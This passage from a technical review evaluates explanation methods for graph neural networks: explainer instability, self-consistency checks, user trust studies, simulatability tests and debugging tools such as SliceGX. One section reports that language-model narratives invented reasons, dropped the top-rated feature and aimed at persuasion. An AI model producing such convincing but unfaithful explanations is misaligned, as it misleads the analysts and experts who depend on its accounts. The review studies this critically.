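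The researchers trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, so the researchers expected degree to be the most important feature, but GNNExplainer often rated neighbours' degree or core number as equally or more important. The ratings also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node states and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently rated unimportant.

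A harder task used four real networks, including the internet and US airports. The models had to distinguish between randomised versions of a network that preserved different amounts of its structure. They again reached perfect accuracy, and the feature ratings again varied with the seed.

The mismatch with theory is weak evidence against GNNExplainer. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A model could therefore separate the two kinds of graph by core number alone, and an explanation that rated this feature highly would be faithful to that model.

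The variation between seeds is more worrying, but it has two possible causes. Each seed produced a newly trained model, which may have solved the task differently, so different explanations could be correct. Or GNNExplainer may have produced different explanations for models that work alike. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer often ranked edges differently when they reran it on the same graph, so at least some of the instability probably comes from the explainer.

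A developer can check this by running the explainer several times on one trained model. If the results differ, a single run is poor evidence of what the model does. If the results agree within each model but differ between models, each explanation may be true of its own model, but none supports a general conclusion such as "GNNs recognise these networks by their degrees".

### Redundant explanations

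Self-explainable GNNs have a similar problem, which *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong et al., 2025) attributes to redundancy. If the penalty on explanation size is too weak, a model can highlight irrelevant edges with little increase in its training loss. The choice of these edges is then largely arbitrary, so models trained with different seeds give different explanations.

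A weak penalty allows redundant explanations, and a strong one encourages degenerate ones. Developers can't rely on accuracy to find the right strength. Choosing the setting with the best held-out accuracy tends to make the penalty too weak, and a model with degenerate explanations can be just as accurate as one with good explanations.

Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate but could reduce its effects by combining the explanations of several independently trained models. Edges that only some of the models highlight are more likely to be irrelevant. Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one. Agreement does not guarantee faithfulness, since all five models might rely on the same code.

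### When a model disagrees with its own explanation

Another check takes less computation because it uses only one model. If an explanation contains everything that mattered, running the model on the explanation alone should produce the same explanation. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the second explanation often differs from the first, either dropping edges or adding new ones. On data with annotated explanations, the changes were mostly in the scores of unimportant edges.

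Their remedy is a short second phase of training. They freeze the part of the network that computes the node states and adjust the extractor and classifier, adding a penalty for any difference between the first and second explanations. In a case study, the explanations from five separately trained SMGNN models were more similar to each other and closer to the human annotations after this second phase.

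In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the inconsistency to message passing. An explanation reduces the weight of most edges, so in the second run each node receives different messages from its neighbours. This changes the node states and the edge scores computed from them. Message passing alone doesn't explain why important edges stay stable. They hypothesise that the model recognises some edges as important or unimportant from the nodes at their ends, so these edges keep their scores, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings.

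To test the hypothesis, the researchers measured whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of neighbouring edges changed more. For SMGNN on one artificial dataset, this correlation was initially stronger for unimportant edges. As they increased the size penalty, the scores of important edges also came to depend on their surroundings. At the highest penalty, accuracy fell from at least 95 per cent to 81 per cent. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation from one model on one dataset.

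The paper also proposes Self-Denoising, which requires no retraining. It runs the model a second time on its own explanation and lowers the score of each edge in proportion to its instability:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the edge's scores in the two runs, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an important bond scores 0.80 in the first run and 0.78 in the second, while an irrelevant one scores 0.85 and then 0.45. The first run wrongly ranks the irrelevant bond higher. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.78 for the important bond and 0.51 for the irrelevant one, so the important bond ranks higher.

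Tai and colleagues tested the method on four self-explainable models and four datasets. It improved agreement with the annotated explanations in all 16 model-dataset pairs, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4 to 6 per cent to the computation. It also improved the results of combining several models, so the two approaches seem to remove different errors.

These gains are mainly in plausibility, because the annotations describe what should matter. Fidelity− improved in some cases and worsened in others, which the researchers attribute partly to the corrected explanations being unlike the graphs the model was trained on. Another possibility is that some edges with unstable scores did influence the original prediction, in which case lowering their scores would make the explanation look better but describe the model less accurately.

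Self-consistency also can't rule out a degenerate explanation. If we give the colour-counting model only the green node, it counts no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie and selects the green node again.

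## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily help people decide when to follow a model. They may still over-rely on it, by following wrong predictions, or under-rely on it, by rejecting correct ones. Researchers have looked for an effect on reliance by asking people how much they trust a model, testing whether they can predict its output, and checking whether they make better decisions with it. These measures can give different results. For example, a fraud analyst may trust a model but be unable to predict its output for the next review.

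### Simulated users

Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) used simulated users in an early test of whether explanations guide trust in GNNs. Their paper, *GraphLIME*, introduced an explainer that lists the node features most closely related to the model's predictions in a node's neighbourhood. They randomly marked 30 per cent of the features in two citation networks as "untrustworthy" and trained GNNs on the data. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the input. The simulated users then had to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations.

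The researchers scored these decisions with F1, which is 100 if users make no mistakes and falls when they trust too many or too few predictions. On Cora, with a GraphSAGE model and ten features per explanation, users scored 95 with GraphLIME, 89 with LIME (an older method that ignores the graph), 78 with GNNExplainer and 40 with randomly chosen features.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the simulated users followed different rules. With GNNExplainer, they rejected a prediction if any untrustworthy feature appeared in the explanation, however little it mattered. With GraphLIME and LIME, they rejected it only if removing the untrustworthy features changed the output of a simple stand-in model. The second rule is much closer to the researchers' definition of an untrustworthy prediction, so it may account for some of GraphLIME's lead.

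In another experiment, researchers added ten meaningless features to the data, and simulated users had to choose the more accurate of two GNNs. They picked the model whose explanations contained fewer of these features. Their choices were more reliable with GraphLIME's explanations than with those from LIME and GNNExplainer, which led to choices only slightly better than guessing.

The simulation shows that the explanations contain information an ideal reader could use, but it can't show whether they help real people. The simulated user knows which features are untrustworthy, notices every one of them and always responds in the same way. A real analyst may not know that a feature is suspect, may overlook it in a list of ten, or may see it as a reason to trust the prediction.

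### Do people say they trust the model more?

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) uses a large language model, GPT-4o, to turn GNNExplainer's output into a written narrative. Cedro and Martens showed 20 researchers and practitioners in machine learning and data science explanations for two GNNs, and asked only for their impressions. One GNN predicted whether a basketball player earned more than the median salary, using the player's statistics and Twitter connections, and the other predicted a film's IMDb rating.

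Each participant saw GNNExplainer's subgraph with its feature scores, the narrative alone, and the two together, in random order. They rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. The average ratings for five of these were:

| Statement | Subgraph and scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
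| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions to others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The narrative alone was significantly better than the subgraph for understanding, satisfaction, convincingness and communication. Its effect on trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The narrative and subgraph together scored higher than the subgraph alone on all eight statements, and 19 of the 20 participants considered the narratives a useful addition.

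The differences are sizeable for a small study, and they suggest that many people, even specialists, find a bare subgraph hard to read. But a person can find an explanation understandable and still misunderstand the model. Higher trust ratings also counted as better whether or not the prediction was correct, so they don't show whether the trust was warranted.

*GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for text over drawings of subgraphs in a study with 60 participants. Its texts explain whole classes of nodes in large graphs, where even a two-hop neighbourhood can contain thousands of nodes and a drawing quickly becomes useless. This is again evidence about what people like to read, not about whether explanations help them decide when to rely on a model.

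Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, came closer to testing whether people respond to the quality of an explanation. They recruited people who had used Google Scholar and presented the study as an evaluation of a search engine. They excluded one person who gave the same answer to everything, and the remaining ten participants each rated ten explanations of how a GNN had classified papers in Cora.

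Each explanation was a subgraph, and for half of them the GNN gave nearly the same output on the subgraph as on the full graph. Each came with two counterfactuals, made by removing part of the subgraph. Participants were much more willing to accept explanations that reproduced the output. They also found a removed part more convincing as a cause if removing it had changed the output more.

This is encouraging because acceptance depended on something true of the model. However, participants could see bar charts of the GNN's output for each graph, so they could judge an explanation by comparing the charts without understanding the subgraph. The 100 ratings also came from only ten people, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Still, an interface can easily show what the model outputs from the explanation alone, which gives users a simple check on sufficiency.

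### Can people predict what the model will do?

An explanation has *simulatability* if it helps someone predict the model's output for new inputs. Liu and colleagues use the same word for small subgraphs that reproduce the model's output. They asked participants to rate how well a subgraph did this, but didn't ask them to predict anything.

Experiments that do ask people to predict a model's output have had mostly disappointing results, at least for other kinds of model. In one experiment, *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gave each crowdworker 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations of a text model's predictions, and asked them to guess the model's output for the other 20. They were right 68 per cent of the time after seeing explanations from LIME, 69 per cent after the model's attention weights and 75 per cent after random explanations. The differences were not statistically significant,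 so the random explanations probably weren't better, but there is no sign that the real ones helped.

Experiments like these are expensive, and people vary so much in ability that small effects are hard to detect. In *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) therefore replaced the people with neural networks. They trained two GNNs, called students, from the same starting weights. One learned only from the correct labels, while the other also learned to reproduce a set of explanations. Neither received explanations during the test. They measured the usefulness of the explanations as the median difference in test performance between the students over 25 repetitions.

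One test used molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, selected so that a nitro group attached to a benzene ring always determined the label. Each student trained on ten molecules.

| Source of the explanations | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Known correct answer | 13 |
| MEGAN, a self-explainable GNN | 12 |
| GNNExplainer | 9 |
| Gradients | 7 |
| Random | 1 (not significant) |

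Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that MEGAN's result may be too favourable, because the students were MEGAN models too. The gains also depend on how hard the task is. On artificial graphs, correct explanations added 12 points when the students had 100 training graphs, but nothing when they had 500, because both students were then almost perfect. Random noise in the explanations only reduced the benefit. But when the researchers replaced at least 80 per cent of the correct explanations with ones that marked an irrelevant pattern, the student did worse than with no explanations.

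This method is of limited use for deciding whether to rely on a model, because the students learn to predict the correct labels, whereas simulatability concerns the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose a fraud model relies on a shortcut and an explainer faithfully marks it. A student trained on that explanation would learn the shortcut too and do badly where it fails, so the explanation would get a low score even though an analyst would benefit greatly from seeing it. The method is better at measuring whether explanations teach something about the task than whether they reveal when the model will fail.

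Language models have a different weakness as stand-ins for human readers, because they can sometimes predict a classifier's mistakes without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts they chose, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 per cent given only the task and the class names, so they were evidently making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations made little difference.

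Hiding the class names created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then simply named the predicted class, which doesn't show how the classifier works. A GNN explainer that did well in such a test might only be leaking the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also uses a language model as judge, says it is an open question how closely these predictions match the way people would understand an explanation.

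### Do people make better decisions?

The most relevant study of GNN explanations, *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), tested decisions by medical experts. It introduced TxGNN, a GNN that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. Its explanations are paths through a graph of medical knowledge, for example from a drug to a gene it acts on and then to a disease. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each assessed 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct.

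With explanations, the participants' accuracy rose by 46 per cent (p = 0.044) and their confidence by 49 per cent (p = 0.004). They also took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

This study checked people's judgements against known answers rather than asking for their opinions. But the gain is hard to interpret because three quarters of the predictions were correct, so someone who accepted all of them would be right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose participants without explanations accepted half of the predictions at random, which gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. If explanations led them to accept 96 per cent, still at random, their accuracy would rise to 73 per cent. This is a relative gain of 46 per cent, even though they would be no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

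The participants probably did more than this, since they spent extra time comparing the paths with what they already knew, and the researchers report that path explanations helped experts identify failures better than other visual designs did. However, over-reliance can show up only on the four wrong predictions, which account for 48 of the 192 judgements, and an overall accuracy figure combines these with the other 144. A future study could include as many wrong predictions as correct ones and report how often people accept each kind. It could also show some participants random paths to check whether the content of the explanation matters.

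*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) compared accurate explanations with faulty ones in a randomised trial with 1,058 participants recruited online. The trial used photographs rather than graphs. Participants guessed the age of a person in a photo, usually after seeing a neural network's guess. Some also saw a map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced the network. The accurate maps came from the network itself and tended to highlight the eyes and the lines on the face. Of the faulty maps, some came from a different network, trained to use a shortcut in the background, and others were random and highlighted areas away from the face. The guesses all came from the same network, so only the explanation differed.

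| What participants saw with the photo | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and an accurate map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from the flawed network | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| The guess, presented as coming from an AI named Pat | 8.0 |

People guessed more accurately when they saw the network's guess, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The maps also had no significant effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close participants' guesses were to the network's. Giving the network a name and a picture worked about as well as an accurate explanation.

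The trial had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year between two groups, so it could have missed smaller effects. The errors were in the expected order, smallest with accurate maps and largest with random ones. But participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.4 for the accurate ones. One participant noticed that the network had recognised the face poorly but accepted its guess because the ages sounded mostly right.

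That participant's reasoning made some sense, since the network was fairly accurate, but people also followed it when it was wrong. For photos where people were usually accurate and the network was not, seeing the network's guess tended to make their guesses worse, and faulty maps didn't stop them from following it. Asking people to guess before they saw the network's answer didn't solve the problem, since their average error was 8.5 years.

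These results may not carry over to GNNs. Anyone can see a wrinkle in a photo, so highlighting it adds little, but a pharmacist may learn something new from a path linking a drug to a gene. The participants also had only a short guide to the maps and no special expertise. Still, the trial is good evidence against the assumption that people will notice a bad explanation and become more cautious.

### Convincing but unfaithful explanations

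An unfaithful explanation can do more harm than none if people don't react to its faults. For example, review t is fraudulent, but the model classifies it as benign because of its honest neighbours b and c. Without an explanation, an analyst might see that t's own suspicion score is as high as it can be and overrule the model. But suppose the analyst reads, "This review is connected to two genuine reviews, a pattern typical of honest customers." This explanation correctly identifies b and c, but the reason it gives for their influence is made up, since the model only averaged four numbers. It still gives the analyst a plausible argument for accepting the wrong classification.

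Written narratives seem especially prone to this, because a language model supplies the connections that make a story persuasive. In one example from GraphXAIN, the GNN predicted that a basketball player had a high salary. GNNExplainer gave its highest feature score to the position "Power Forward-Center". The narrative omitted this and discussed the second-highest feature, the small forward position. It said that such players often earn more because they are versatile, a reason that nothing in GNNExplainer's output supports. The narrative also presented the player's Twitter connections as support for the prediction, although one of the most heavily weighted links led to a low-paid player.

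Cedro and Martens acknowledge that language models may be more prone to make things up when they work with graphs. Their participants rated how convincing the narratives were, so the ratings don't show whether the narratives were true to the GNN. Persuasion is also a goal in *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), which uses a language model to explain GNNs and lists being "persuasive in justifying the model's decision" among its criteria for explanations. Another of its criteria, that explanations should help users assess whether they can trust a classification, is more useful because users may find that they can't.

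A narrative can also accurately describe a subgraph that is itself misleading. Azzolin and colleagues showed that a self-explainable GNN may display nodes unrelated to how it reached its prediction. An isolated violet node might puzzle a user, but they would have less reason to be suspicious after reading a fluent paragraph about why violet nodes matter.

### Designing explanations for particular users

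The results may be weak because researchers have been testing explanations designed for themselves. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (BK, Ganesan and colleagues, 2021) reports from industrial projects that end users usually find subgraphs hard to understand and that even developers struggle to say what an acceptable explanation would be. *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a February 2026 conference tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues, argues that explanations should suit the reader, contain the right amount of information and let users ask further questions. It also says that it remains an open question how explanations affect users' perceptions and actions.

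An explanation's content should depend on the decision it supports. A developer looking for a fault may want to know how the model's internal states change from layer to layer. A fraud analyst needs to know who t's neighbours are and whether each one raised or lowered the score. Teufel and colleagues review earlier experiments on detecting deceptive text, which found it essential to show whether each piece of evidence counted for or against a label. Live feedback was also crucial, and simple explanations seemed more useful than complicated ones from deep learning.

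TxGNN takes this approach. Its developers chose paths over other designs after finding that paths improved clinicians' comprehension and satisfaction. They also checked the explanations against the model. Keeping only the 15 per cent or so of edges that the explainer rated as important lowered predictive performance slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886 (where 1 is perfect), while keeping only the remaining edges lowered it to 0.628. Related tools for drug researchers let users explore explanations themselves. According to *molIEreVIS*, DrugExplorer groups similar paths so that experts can compare them at different levels of detail, and HypoChainer lets them question a language model whose answers draw on existing links in the graph.

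A text explanation can also be a rule that is tested against the model. In GnnXemplar, a language model writes a rule as a short computer program, and the system tests how well the rule's answers match the GNN's on sample nodes. The language model revises the rule until it is accurate enough or the attempts run out, then translates it into plain English. A rule for fraudulent accounts might specify an average transaction below $100, more than ten transactions a week and a transaction frequency unlike that of most neighbours. Testing guards against explanations that contradict the model's outputs. However, a rule can still match the outputs without describing how the GNN produces them, for example if fraudulent accounts also share some other feature that the GNN actually uses.

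BK and colleagues suggest supporting an explanation with separate evidence. If a GNN predicts that two people in a graph are married, the interface can show other paths that connect them and a sentence from a news article about their wedding. The article played no part in the prediction, so it doesn't explain the model. But it may be more useful than a faithful subgraph to someone who only needs to know whether this one prediction is right. It would be little help to a developer, because a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason and then be wrong about other couples.

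## Can explanations locate the source of a wrong prediction?

An explanation helps a developer correct a wrong prediction only if it identifies what caused the error. In real data nobody knows the cause for certain, so in the best tests researchers introduce a known cause and check whether explainers identify it.

### Planting a known cause

*BAGEL* uses two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. The researchers collect the papers that a trained GNN misclassifies, link each one to ten training papers with the correct label, and retrain the GNN. If it now classifies a paper correctly, they attribute the change to the added links, which they call decoys. An explainer then has to find the decoys. Its precision is the share of the nodes it returns that are decoys, and its recall is the share of the ten decoys that it returns.

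The planted links correct errors, whereas a developer who is debugging looks for the cause of an error. In both cases, the task is to find the links that changed a prediction.

The retrained GCN correctly classified 79 of the 88 papers that the original had misclassified on Cora, and 229 of 329 on CiteSeer. Most explainers returned 20 nodes, so their precision was always half their recall and could not exceed 0.5. The exception was Zorro, which returned between 14 and 45 nodes because it adds nodes and features one at a time until they are enough to preserve the prediction. The table shows recall.

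| Explainer | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Zorro | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gradients | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Gradients times input | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
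| PGM-Explainer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

GNNExplainer did best, and some other methods did no better than guessing. Explanations that included nearly the whole neighbourhood had a precision of about 0.11, so 20 nodes picked at random would contain about two decoys, a recall of 0.22. PGM-Explainer did no better than match that recall for the GCN on Cora, and all four gradient methods fell far below it for the GCN on CiteSeer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) cites a similar finding that explainers may struggle to beat randomly selected edges on some datasets.

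GNNExplainer's high recall may also be less impressive than it looks. Every decoy is a direct neighbour of the paper, and papers in Cora have only about four other neighbours on average. An explainer that listed direct neighbours first would usually find all ten decoys in its top 20, regardless of how the model used them. BAGEL doesn't compare GNNExplainer with this baseline. Retraining also changes the whole model, so the predictions for some papers may have become correct for reasons unrelated to their own decoys.

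### Faults in the data, the model and the input

Errors can have other causes, such as wrong labels or a damaged model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested more than a dozen explanation methods on image classifiers, with faults planted in the training data, the model's weights and the inputs at test time.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the explanations showed |
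|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the data | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels in the data | Flipped 10 per cent of the training labels | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged model | Reset the weights to random values, starting with the last layer | Guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed |
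| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | They sometimes looked normal, although most ranked the pixels very differently |

The tests included all four gradient methods from BAGEL. On images, these methods can expose a shortcut such as the background, and none of them missed the damaged weights. But they are unlikely to identify wrong labels. They also help little with unfamiliar inputs, because the change in ranking is visible only in comparison with an explanation from a model trained on the right kind of image.

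It is unclear how far this applies to graphs. Gradient methods found the background in photographs but missed nearly all the decoys for the GCN on CiteSeer. Adebayo and colleagues did not test GNNExplainer, Zorro or PGM-Explainer. A developer who uses guided backpropagation on a GNN should reset the model's last layer and check whether the explanations change.

In a study from the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and explanations, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Depending on the explanation method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained with wrong labels.

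Participants rejected the models with the other faults mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Most noticed that the explanation for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on explanations in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves. In fraud detection, for example, people often can't tell at a glance that a review is fake.

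Developers often don't know what kind of shortcut to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this harder case and concludes that post hoc explanations may not help developers detect such shortcuts. Shortcuts can be harder to recognise in a graph than in an image, because a highlighted link between two reviews looks like any other link, while highlighted sky behind every bird is easy to recognise as a shortcut.

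### Finding the layer where the error begins

The methods so far look for the cause in the input. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliceGX*, also look for the point inside the network where the prediction goes wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep the first l layers of the trained GNN and leave out the rest.
2. Feed the node's state after layer l directly into the final predictor, the part of the network that turns the last layer's states into labels. This requires states of the same size at every layer.
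3. Repeat this for each layer to find the first one that gives the wrong label.
4. Search the node's l-hop neighbourhood for a small connected subgraph that accounts for the output at that layer.

The search in step 4 looks for a set of nodes $V_s$ with a high score

$$f = \gamma I(V_s) + (1-\gamma) D(V_s)$$

where I is the share of the graph's nodes that the chosen nodes strongly influence, and D is the share that lie near a chosen node but have a clearly different state. D keeps the search from picking many similar nodes, and γ sets the balance between the two. SliceGX adds nodes two at a time, then adds any "connector" nodes needed to link them to the target. The result therefore separates nodes that influenced the output from those that only passed messages along.

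SliceGX then checks the subgraph. The shortened and full networks must first assign the node the same label when they receive the whole graph. It must also be true either that the subgraph alone preserves that label in both networks, or that removing it changes the label in both. If no subgraph passes, SliceGX returns the entire l-hop neighbourhood.

At the final layer, SliceGX had better fidelity than six other explainers on all six datasets. On YelpChi, a graph of 45,954 reviews, its Fidelity+ was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for GNNExplainer. However, Yu and colleagues set the explanation size to 5 per cent of each graph's nodes, which for YelpChi is about 2,300 reviews, too many for a person to inspect to diagnose one error.

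In one case study, a three-layer GCN classified a fraudulent YelpChi review (6515) as benign. The predictor gave the correct label when attached after layer 1 or layer 2 and the wrong one only after layer 3. Yu and colleagues compared the explanations for layers 2 and 3 and traced the error to review 306, a benign review three hops away. They suggest fine-tuning the third layer or switching to a two-layer GNN, but they did not measure whether either change would help.

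A node three hops away can't affect the output before layer 3, so the diagnosis fits the timing of the error. But layer 3 also brings in every other node at that distance, and because YelpChi has about 7.7 million edges, three hops may reach much of the graph. Disconnecting review 306 and checking whether the model then classifies review 6515 correctly would be a more direct test. A two-layer GNN might classify review 6515 correctly but misclassify other reviews that need the third layer.

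### Can the final predictor read earlier layers?

SliceGX assumes that a predictor trained on states from the last layer also gives meaningful labels for states from earlier layers. This assumption can fail even in a simple network. Suppose layer 1 of a review model averages the suspicion scores, while layer 2 averages again and subtracts the result from 1. The predictor learns to output "fraudulent" for values below 0.4. If a fraudulent review has an average of 0.9 in both layers, its final value is 0.1 and the model classifies it correctly. But if we attach the predictor after layer 1, it receives 0.9 and outputs "benign". SliceGX would place the first error at layer 1, although nothing went wrong there.

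An alternative is to train a new predictor for each layer. Yu and colleagues decided against this because it takes time and creates a different model, whose labels may still differ from the original's. The objection is reasonable, but a new predictor would at least show whether the states at layer 2 contain enough information to identify the fraud.

Yu and colleagues defend reusing the original predictor but don't test whether it works on the output of earlier layers. A simple test would be to measure the accuracy of each shortened network on many reviews. If the two-layer version labels almost every review as fraudulent, its correct answer for review 6515 means very little.

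They rely instead on the requirement that the shortened and full networks output the same label. But for review 6515, the shortened networks at layers 1 and 2 output "fraudulent", while the full network outputs "benign". This safeguard therefore can't support the diagnosis, or any other that depends on the label changing between layers.

### Fine-tuning the suspected layer

In October 2026 members of the same group presented SliceGXQ, an interactive tool built on SliceGX. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how users fill in a form or write a short query to choose the model, the node, the layers and the maximum size of the explanation. They can also require the explanation to contain a particular pattern, such as a path between fraudulent reviews. SliceGXQ returns only explanations that pass its checks, but the researchers defer the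 question of how many fail.

In their demonstration, a user asks about review 5571 in YelpChi. The explanations for layers 1 and 2 show a nearby review as benign, but the explanation for layer 3 shows it as fraudulent. The user therefore suspects the third layer and fine-tunes only that layer. Test accuracy rises from 74.2 to 83.9 per cent.

This measured improvement doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Fine-tuning layer 1 or 2 might have helped just as much, but the researchers don't report that comparison. They say the figure illustrates the workflow and does not demonstrate a causal advantage of the third layer. Accuracy is also a poor measure for fraud detection if most reviews are honest, because a model can then improve its score by outputting "benign" more often.

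*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes judging explanations by how much a model's test performance improves after people act on them, for example by removing features or retraining on corrected explanations. For SliceGXQ, a fair version of this test would also apply the same amount of fine-tuning to a randomly chosen layer, and attribute to the explanation only any improvement beyond that baseline.

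### Editing the graph by hand

Developers can also test a suspected cause by changing the graph and rerunning the model. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a tool that lets users add or delete nodes and edges and see the new prediction and explanation. It also describes two earlier visual tools: GNNLens, which helps users diagnose errors, and CorGIE, which shows how a graph corresponds to the node states that a GNN computes from it.

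In one example, a GCN classified paper 1536 in Cora as "Neural Networks" when the correct label was "Theory". The GCN had also misclassified three of the paper's four neighbours as "Neural Networks". When Singh and Mukherjea deleted the link to one of these, paper 2580, the prediction for paper 1536 became correct.

Singh and Mukherjea take the result of deleting the link to paper 2580 as confirmation of GNNExplainer's findings, but GNNExplainer had given all four links nearly the same score, 0.73 or 0.74, so it didn't single out that link. The list of neighbours with their true and predicted labels was a more useful clue, and it requires no explainer. Since Singh and Mukherjea report deleting only one link, it is also unclear whether deleting another would have worked equally well.

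The error may lie in how the GCN represents paper 2580 rather than in the link itself. Paper 2580 is also a theory paper, so a good model should be able to use the link.

Counterfactual explainers automate this kind of search, but Villia and colleagues conclude that methods that also add edges still need to become more general, efficient and reliable. Editing by hand lets people use what they know about the data, but they can try only a few changes. Singh and Mukherjea's tool also reruns the model on the full graph after every edit, which is slow for large graphs. Singh and Mukherjea haven't yet tested whether the tool helps people find faults faster or more accurately.

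### Rules that expose shortcuts

A global explanation may make it easier to find a fault that affects many predictions. Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, search for rules that describe when a GNN assigns a particular label, such as "a node of type B linked to an A and to a C". The search starts with short random rules, then repeatedly adds conditions and keeps the best rules.

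The test used a larger version of BA-Shapes in which every node has a type. Each house has an A at the top, two Bs in the middle and two Cs at the bottom. The rest of the graph contains all three types and a fourth, D, which never occurs in a house. The GNN predicted whether each B belonged to a house, and it was right 97 per cent of the time.

Köhler and Heindorf scored the rules in two ways. The first was fidelity, here the share of nodes for which the rule and the GNN give the same label. The rules with the highest fidelity, 97 per cent, described the house. The second was the GNN's output on random graphs built to satisfy the rule. The rules with the highest output included links to D nodes and scored far above the house rules on this measure, although their fidelity was only about 50 per cent. In the highest-scoring graph, removing all links between B and D nodes cut the output from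 12.5 to 5.9, a larger drop than from removing any type of link found in a house.

They conclude that the GNN learned spurious correlations, but the high output may be an erratic response to graphs unlike any in the training data, rather than a shortcut in the usual sense. Every node outside the houses has at least three links, and 40 per cent of the nodes there are Ds, so roughly 78 per cent or more of the Bs outside a house should have a D neighbour. A B in a house rarely has one, because only one link joins each house to the rest of the graph. In the training data, a link to a D is therefore evidence against the label, and a model that treated it as strong evidence in favour would make many mistakes.

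The fault could still matter if someone can create unusual graphs on purpose, as fraudsters can. A developer who looked only at the high-fidelity rules would miss the fault, because those rules describe the model's normal behaviour. Rules that maximise the output can reveal extreme behaviour, but the developer then has to check whether similar patterns occur in real data and lead to wrong predictions. Köhler and Heindorf used only artificial data and did not try to repair the model.

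## What have explanations shown about models used in drug discovery?

Drug discovery is a good place to test explanations because chemists can check them by experiment. If an explainer highlights a group of atoms, a chemist can change that group and measure whether the molecule still works, or look at a three-dimensional structure to see whether those atoms touch the protein the molecule binds to. Much of this research concerns *ligands*, small molecules that bind to a protein, and their *binding affinity*, or how strongly they bind. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, so a model that predicted affinity well would save laboratories many measurements.

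### Accurate models that learned the wrong rule

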